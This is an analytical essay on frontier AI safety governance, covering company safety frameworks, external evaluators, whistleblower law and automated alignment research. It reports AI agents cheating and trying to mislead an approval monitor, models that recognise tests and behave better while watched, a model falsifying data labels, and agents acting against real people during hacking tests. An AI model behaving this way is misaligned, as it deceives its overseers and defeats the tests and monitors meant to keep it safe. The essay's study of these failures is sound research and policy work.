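Testing whether a model has crossed a safety threshold involves judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

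### What an outsider can check

It is hard for outsiders to confirm even that a company ran its tests on time. After its framework's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. The delay was trivial, and the company deserves credit for admitting it, but outsiders knew about it only because the company told them. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. That change may have been sensible, but a reader can't tell from the new wording alone whether a company has fixed a bad rule or loosened an inconvenient one.

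The quality of a test is even harder to judge. In the same review, Anthropic said that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try a task many times and keeping the best answer. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A test with one attempt has a 10% chance of revealing this ability, while a test with 20 attempts has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). The company can truthfully report either way that it tested the model, much as surgical teams recorded time outs that they had only half completed.

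Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for doubt. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. That was too late to catch the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't learn about by questioning the model. And some models can tell when they are being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the July breach supports the paper's argument.

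Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has since begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

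Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared this arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor can give orders and METR can only publish. But publishing can be useful even without that authority. The federal reviewers who found that American hospitals had missed half of the harm to patients did not run the hospitals either. They did, however, have a legal right to request records, whereas METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it.

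OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Outsiders find it hardest to verify whether a test result changed a decision, because they would need to know what the company would have done otherwise. Verification is easier if the company writes down in advance what it will do in response to each result. Anthropic used to have a rule of this kind.

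### The promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

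Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the newspaper's explanation left a lot out but was not wrong, and reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word.

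According to Quartz (2026), the company later argued more fully that pausing alone would change who leads the field and do little else. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Checking would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

This argument works best if the danger comes mainly from whichever company is ahead, and if Anthropic's rivals are less careful. The suspension of heart surgery at Bristol saved babies because other hospitals did the same operations more safely. Anthropic believes it is in the opposite position. But the argument is weaker for accidents that any developer can have. Suppose three companies each have a 2% chance a year of a serious escape by a model. If one of them stops, the chance of at least one escape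 falls from 5.9% to 4.0%, whoever is in the lead. (The numbers are invented, and the other two might take more risks to win the customers of the third.)

Critics attacked the change again when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers' complaint about weakened pledges referred to the February rewrite in particular, and that they also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

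The statement's main charge is that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its reputation. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Casper, who thinks AI safety is mainly an institutional problem; MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who thinks the core of the problem is the missing technical method; and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The number of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the statement doesn't compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals, which the organisers say are also racing.

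On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

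Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't punish the company for a short delay.

The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to, but it can't show that Anthropic would stop if stopping were expensive, which is what the old promise was for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders have no way to tell what evidence would convince the company.

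Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which companies competing for staff and customers adopt each other's good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Contact between peers may also have driven much of the improvement in Michigan's intensive care units. Altman's pledge, made after Anthropic's, is a recent example in AI, though OpenAI's weaker agreements show the limits of imitation. But if the company best known for caution gives up a promise, its rivals have less reason to make one.

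### The dismissals at OpenAI

A framework also depends on staff who will say that a test went badly or that a safeguard doesn't work. On 1 October 2026, CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) and other outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three denied misconduct in a public letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

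ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

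OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't judge between these accounts. Both could be partly true, since a researcher may think an evaluator needs a document that company policy forbids sharing.

In the letter, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three also say that communications about the firing have made former colleagues "afraid to speak" in ways that used to be an integral part of working there. The three have a grievance and no longer work at OpenAI, but the fear is plausible even if the dismissals were justified. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three were fired for breaking will probably be more cautious than it requires, and may tell METR less than it needs to know. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing the rule. It could also ask its staff whether they feel safe raising concerns, as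 English hospitals do, and publish the answers.

The dismissals followed several reorganisations. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two more safety teams had closed by February 2026. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied this and said that the leaders of this work all reported to its head of safety. Moving safety staff into other teams can give them more influence over products, but it can also leave them reporting to the managers whose work they are supposed to question. Airlines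 avoid this conflict by having their safety teams report separately to the board.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

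SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a company can take grave risks with AI without breaking any law. SB 53 also protects disclosures only when they are made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to act. It does not protect disclosures to the public or to private evaluators such as METR. Researchers who share a concern with an outside evaluator therefore depend on their employer's permission, even when the employer has invited the evaluator in.

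Companies can offer more than the law requires. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy against retaliation, which gives staff several ways to report breaches of its framework and lets them ask informally whether something counts as one. But the strength of such a policy is limited by what the framework commits the company to do. Under the old version, the company promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so an employee could have reported it for carrying on. That promise has since been removed, so the same decision may no longer be a breach. The change also affects employees' legal protection, because SB 53 protects staff who report that a company is violating its own published framework.

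### Lessons from other disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers are repeating other industries' mistakes. (AUC is a common measure of model performance.) In their view, people inside the organisations involved in the disasters they discuss knew about the hazards, but money, politics and rank kept anyone from acting on them. The paper, published in July, lists six "unlearned lessons".

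| Unlearned lesson | Example from a past failure | How it appears in AI, according to Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger: some engineers knew that cold weather could make the space shuttle's rockets fail | Companies treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX: business pressure suppressed safety work | Goals reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
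| Permanent rush | USS *Scorpion*: the navy cut short an overhaul of a submarine, which was later lost | Talk of a race; short product cycles |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: staff changed a risk model after it gave a bad result | Research on harms goes to lawyers or publicists |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl: investigators found no single failed component | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
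| Passing on responsibility | Uber: prosecutors charged the safety driver after a self-driving car killed somebody | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

An internal test at the bank had shown that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank responded by changing the test's assumptions, and about two and a half years later rising rates contributed to its failure. An AI company that raises a threshold in its safety framework as its models approach it could be making the same mistake, or it could be correcting a badly drawn threshold. This is one reason to have an outsider review the change.

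Kroll and colleagues warn against installing a safety culture as if it were software. They also doubt the value of official dissenters, because experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't genuine. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. It also matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that critics don't have to argue for this each time. Anthropic's promise to pause was an agreement of this kind, as was the one in Michigan's intensive care units, under which colleagues stopped a doctor who skipped a precaution.

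The paper's weakness is its choice of cases. It starts from disasters and looks back for causes, with no comparison group of rushed, overconfident organisations that never had a disaster. Many companies are rushed and overconfident, so these traits may be common in failures but of little use for predicting them. The paper also deliberately leaves out risks from hypothetical future AI, so it has little to offer MIRI, which mainly fears a system that no organisation would know how to control.

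### Whether the practices would transfer

Some people who work on AI risk expect most practices from aviation and medicine to fail in AI research. One of them argues that checklists suit work that people understand well enough to know which steps matter, and that AI research is mostly not like that. If companies import expensive routines that don't fit, staff will perform them for show and get used to skipping them. In her study of the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance. The same critic argues that hospitals are a poor model because they have nearly eliminated a few visible errors while harming patients in many other ways.

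The two sides agree more than they appear to. Kroll and colleagues also rely on Vaughan, and they criticize audits and paperwork that companies adopt without asking whether these measures improve safety. The critic would keep aviation's culture of reporting mistakes and its training that helps junior crew challenge a captain.

The medical evidence supports the critic on checklists. The precautions for central lines worked because researchers already knew that each one prevented infections. The surgical checklist included several items of doubtful value and had no clear effect in Ontario, and video later showed that teams elsewhere completed about half of the items they recorded as done. An AI framework is more like the surgical checklist, because nobody has shown that its tests predict disasters. The critic is also right about total harm, since around one in four hospital patients is still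 harmed.

The medical evidence on dissent favours Kroll and colleagues. At Mid Staffordshire, warnings failed because the managers who received them cared more about a budget and a target. The same could happen at an AI company, and seeing this takes no theory of how AI models work. Surgical teams at American veterans' hospitals learned to challenge each other, and deaths probably fell somewhat faster there as a result, though chance could explain the difference. Programmes aimed at culture in general did much worse. The Safer Patients Initiative in UK hospitals hardly changed staff attitudes, which fits the warning that nobody can install a culture.

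Amodei wants to borrow on a much larger scale, through an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would require technical testing of frontier models and could block or reverse a release. Using that power well would require understanding the technology, although having it would not. In Michigan, a nurse could see that a doctor had not put on a gown, but a regulator or safety researcher who wants to stop a training run may have only a subjective estimate, like Anthropic's for Opus 4.6. A manager with a deadline can always interpret such an estimate as support for continuing.

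## Frontier AI risks that have no proven remedy

Nurses in Michigan could insist on a gown because researchers already knew that sterile barriers prevent infections. Some AI risks can also be reduced with precautions that require no scientific discovery. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its testing.

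Other AI risks are more like a disease without a treatment. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and "alignment is not solved". A law can make every company use the best available method, but it won't prevent harm if that method doesn't work. In the simple model of harm used earlier for hospitals, efficacy would be zero, so full use would not help.

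Research can make an untreatable risk treatable. For some faults this is happening quickly, and AI is doing much of the work.

### Faults that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults in small models that anyone can download. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods. They tried each method for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the other agents. They continued for up to 48 hours.

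Three to five existing tests for each fault supplied the scores. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve, so they had to improve on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same paper, gives the best result for each fault.

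| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
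| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each fault, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

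The weak result for sycophancy casts some doubt on Casper's claim that by the end of 2023 researchers understood the problem well enough to prevent it in ChatGPT. He may still be right, since a large company can train a model for far longer than half an hour. But researchers can evidently understand a fault and still lack a quick, complete fix.

Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning idea was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human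 researcher $150, so being able to try 150 ideas is a real advantage.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on audits of the same ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. The unfinished version had already received some of that training, and Chen and colleagues caution that the ten faults don't cover all of alignment. The result is still early evidence that a model can help align a stronger one.

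Developers can also design tests based on accidents. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this sort of progress whack-a-mole. It points out that AISI saw GPT-6 Astra take malicious actions in up to 12% of simulated cases where the limits on internet use were unclear. Apollo Research caught the model falsifying data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's. Training may remove the behaviour that a test provokes without removing its cause.

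### Faults that are rare, hidden or hard to judge

The agents in these experiments needed a score that they could try to improve. They would have no score for a fault that nobody had thought of, or one that was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build a test. Existing tests can also miss rare faults. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million uses, a test with 100,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but it would happen about 100 times a day if people used the model a billion times a day.

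Some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect alignment work on these faults to progress more slowly than capability, because each experiment takes so long.

The researchers also caught their agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents just resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that had to approve each plan. One agent reasoned that it could defend a banned technique "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

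People may struggle to check such work even if nothing is hidden. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, written up in dense jargon. Researchers who read the records often formed false impressions.

No score measures progress on the hardest AI safety questions. One example, from *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research done by AI agents on such questions could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. The company would combine many findings into one overall assessment, but the findings would share assumptions, and the agents that produced them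 would share weights and training data.

Multiple reviews are much less likely to catch a flaw if the reviewers make the same mistakes. If three independent reviews each have a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw, all three will miss it one time in 1,000, but reviewers with the same blind spot could all miss it one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers have shared biases too.

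Deciding which research to do is another task without a reliable score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers.

Even Fable 5's score of 60% may be partly luck. Somebody guessing would have about a 4% chance of getting at least 55 of the 92 pairs right. The study tested 19 models, so if all of them had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is about a half ($1 - 0.96^{19} \approx 0.54$). However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests some real ability. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce.

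The human figure of 77% also needs careful reading, because it covers only pairs that a researcher judged with strong confidence after a discussion and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. So the models failed to match human judgement on a subject where human judgement is unreliable. Because the test measures agreement with researchers, it also can't show whether the proposals they preferred would make AI safer.

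Models do much better at designing experiments for a fixed problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with the best of at least two human experts on each of eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If AI speeds up research whose results can be scored while people remain slow at the rest, models could become more capable long before the hardest safety questions are answered.

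### Models that recognise a test

Testers can't assume that an AI model behaves the same way during a test as it does in use. English auditors didn't have this problem when they searched cupboards for potassium ampoules.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work in a single setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. Other companies' models also notice tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, who reports this of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

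A company can appear to be making its models safer when they are only getting better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of risky situations in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 2% of tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will halve to 1%. The company, its outside evaluators and a regulator could all conclude that the new model was safer.

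Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose of the evaluation, or a false one, shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A test score may therefore depend on what the model infers the test is for, and evaluators cannot correct for this by assuming that models are always somewhat worse than they look.

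A company can also monitor a model as it works, often by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some of them "faster than we anticipated".

Unreliable measurement is a technical problem that affects every institutional fix. A safety framework can require a company to stop at a certain threshold, and an independent evaluator can insist that it does, but neither helps if the measurement is wrong. Surgical researchers got around misleading checklist forms by filming operations. OpenAI has similarly begun to track the difference between tests and real use. This works for behaviour that is already common in real use, but people need to know about the most dangerous abilities, such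 as helping somebody make a biological weapon, before anyone uses them.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

Line infections were frequent enough for hospitals to learn from. At Michigan's starting rate, a typical intensive care unit would have had about four every quarter, so its staff could see within a year whether they were improving. AI catastrophes will hopefully never be frequent enough to learn from in this way, but a record without any would be weak evidence of safety. If developers released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 6%, because at that risk there would be about a 5% chance of no catastrophe in 50 releases ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$). Each model also differs from the last, so even a long record might not apply to the next one.

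Each infection also harmed one patient, and the hospital was still there to do better with the next. Even after Bristol's failure, other hospitals could take over the operations. Shapira worries that the first serious mistake with a far more capable AI system would leave nobody able to correct it.

Medicine has plenty of experience of people gaming measurements. Hospital staff know which ward an auditor is visiting, and some of them falsified waiting times at Stafford and ticked off checks that surgical teams had not made. But in those cases the hazard itself wasn't doing the gaming, and a hazard such as bacteria can't change its behaviour in response to an audit.

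Hospitals also had less to lose, since stocking chlorhexidine set them back little, whereas Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for Anthropic. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One models a technology race and finds that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

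*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the term "dangerous valley" for the problem Krueger described, in which a partly aligned system becomes worth selling before it is safe enough for the public. By contrast, a partial remedy for line infections did not tempt hospitals to insert many more lines. Guest and colleagues still think that alignment work is extremely valuable and that governments can manage its side effects.

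In some ways AI is easier to make safe than a hospital. A surgeon can't do the same operation on the same patient both with and without a checklist, but testers can copy a model and run it hundreds of times with one line changed. Any difference in the results then can't be due to a trend that was already under way. In two days, the agents that Chen et al. studied tried more training methods than the number of interventions an intensive care unit could try in a generation.

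Developers can also fix a fault before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI gave the group access to the model on 26 October. One early version had the separate filters for dangerous biology disabled, and the testers found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. They reported this on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. It released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. Still, few hospitals have corrected a fault so quickly, or before it reached a patient.

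Companies can also learn from a series of smaller failures. AISI described its own accident as one of several in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended. Companies could pool such cases, as insurers pooled records of rare anaesthetic accidents.

These advantages help considerably with faults that testers can provoke or that worsen gradually. They help much less with a model that behaves well until it gets an opportunity to misbehave that no test offered. A developer can withdraw a model only if it still controls every copy. If MIRI is right that the hardest faults will appear only in systems too capable for anyone to correct, what developers learn from smaller failures may come too late or be wrong.

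### Limits on development and use

When a hazard has no remedy, people can still reduce their exposure to it, as England did by stopping heart operations on newborns at Bristol. For AI, this means limiting which systems companies build or how they use them. A limit on public release is easier to enforce, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. A limit on development addresses dangers during testing too, but it costs more and is harder to check.

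Somebody needs the authority to refuse the deployment of an AI system. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block any deployment that poses more risk than society is willing to accept. They also want it to be possible to change or withdraw a deployment if serious problems emerge later.

The regulator would rely on the same unreliable tests as everybody else, so the burden of proof would matter a great deal. Doubtful evidence would delay a model's release if the company had to show that the model is safe, but would allow it if the regulator had to show that the model is dangerous. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's rule is to keep whichever policy looks safer until clear evidence supports the alternative, which would favour delay.

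Limits also need something that inspectors can count. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would control advanced chips, much as nuclear agreements control the materials for bombs, and MIRI's draft treaty would put large groups of chips in facilities open to inspection. Counting chips is closer to looking for potassium ampoules than to reading a checklist form, because inspectors would be checking the hazard's main ingredient. But a fixed limit on computing protects less as researchers learn to build more capable models with the same amount. Their ideas are also hard to keep secret. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and one author in Hatz's review concludes that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind.

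A limit that leaves out one reckless developer could make matters worse. If five developers do equal amounts of dangerous work and four of them stop, the total risk falls by 80%, provided the fifth carries on as before. But if the fifth takes over enough customers and staff to double its work, and hurries enough to make each project three times as risky, the total rises by 20% ($0.2 \times 2 \times 3 = 1.2$). The numbers are invented, but they show why Guest and colleagues also want strong security around model weights, restrictions on releasing the most powerful models openly, and a way to keep large computing clusters from malicious groups.

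Countries will join an international agreement only if they expect to benefit. After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better, according to one analysis that Hatz cites, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. According to the same analysis, a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

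Some support for limits comes from inside the industry. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, have signed an open letter to the US government. The letter asks for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but not for an immediate slowdown.

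A limit would mainly give researchers time to find a remedy, because very capable AI has no equivalent of the surgeons elsewhere who could take over Bristol's operations. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expresses doubt that human researchers can work fast enough, and concludes that society must either hold capability back a great deal or automate the research. These options are compatible. The agents that reduced the ten faults ran on an existing model, so a ban on more capable models would not have stopped them.

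Governments would also have to decide when to lift the limit. They would need evidence that a remedy worked on systems they had not yet allowed anyone to build, and tests on weaker models can provide only part of that evidence.
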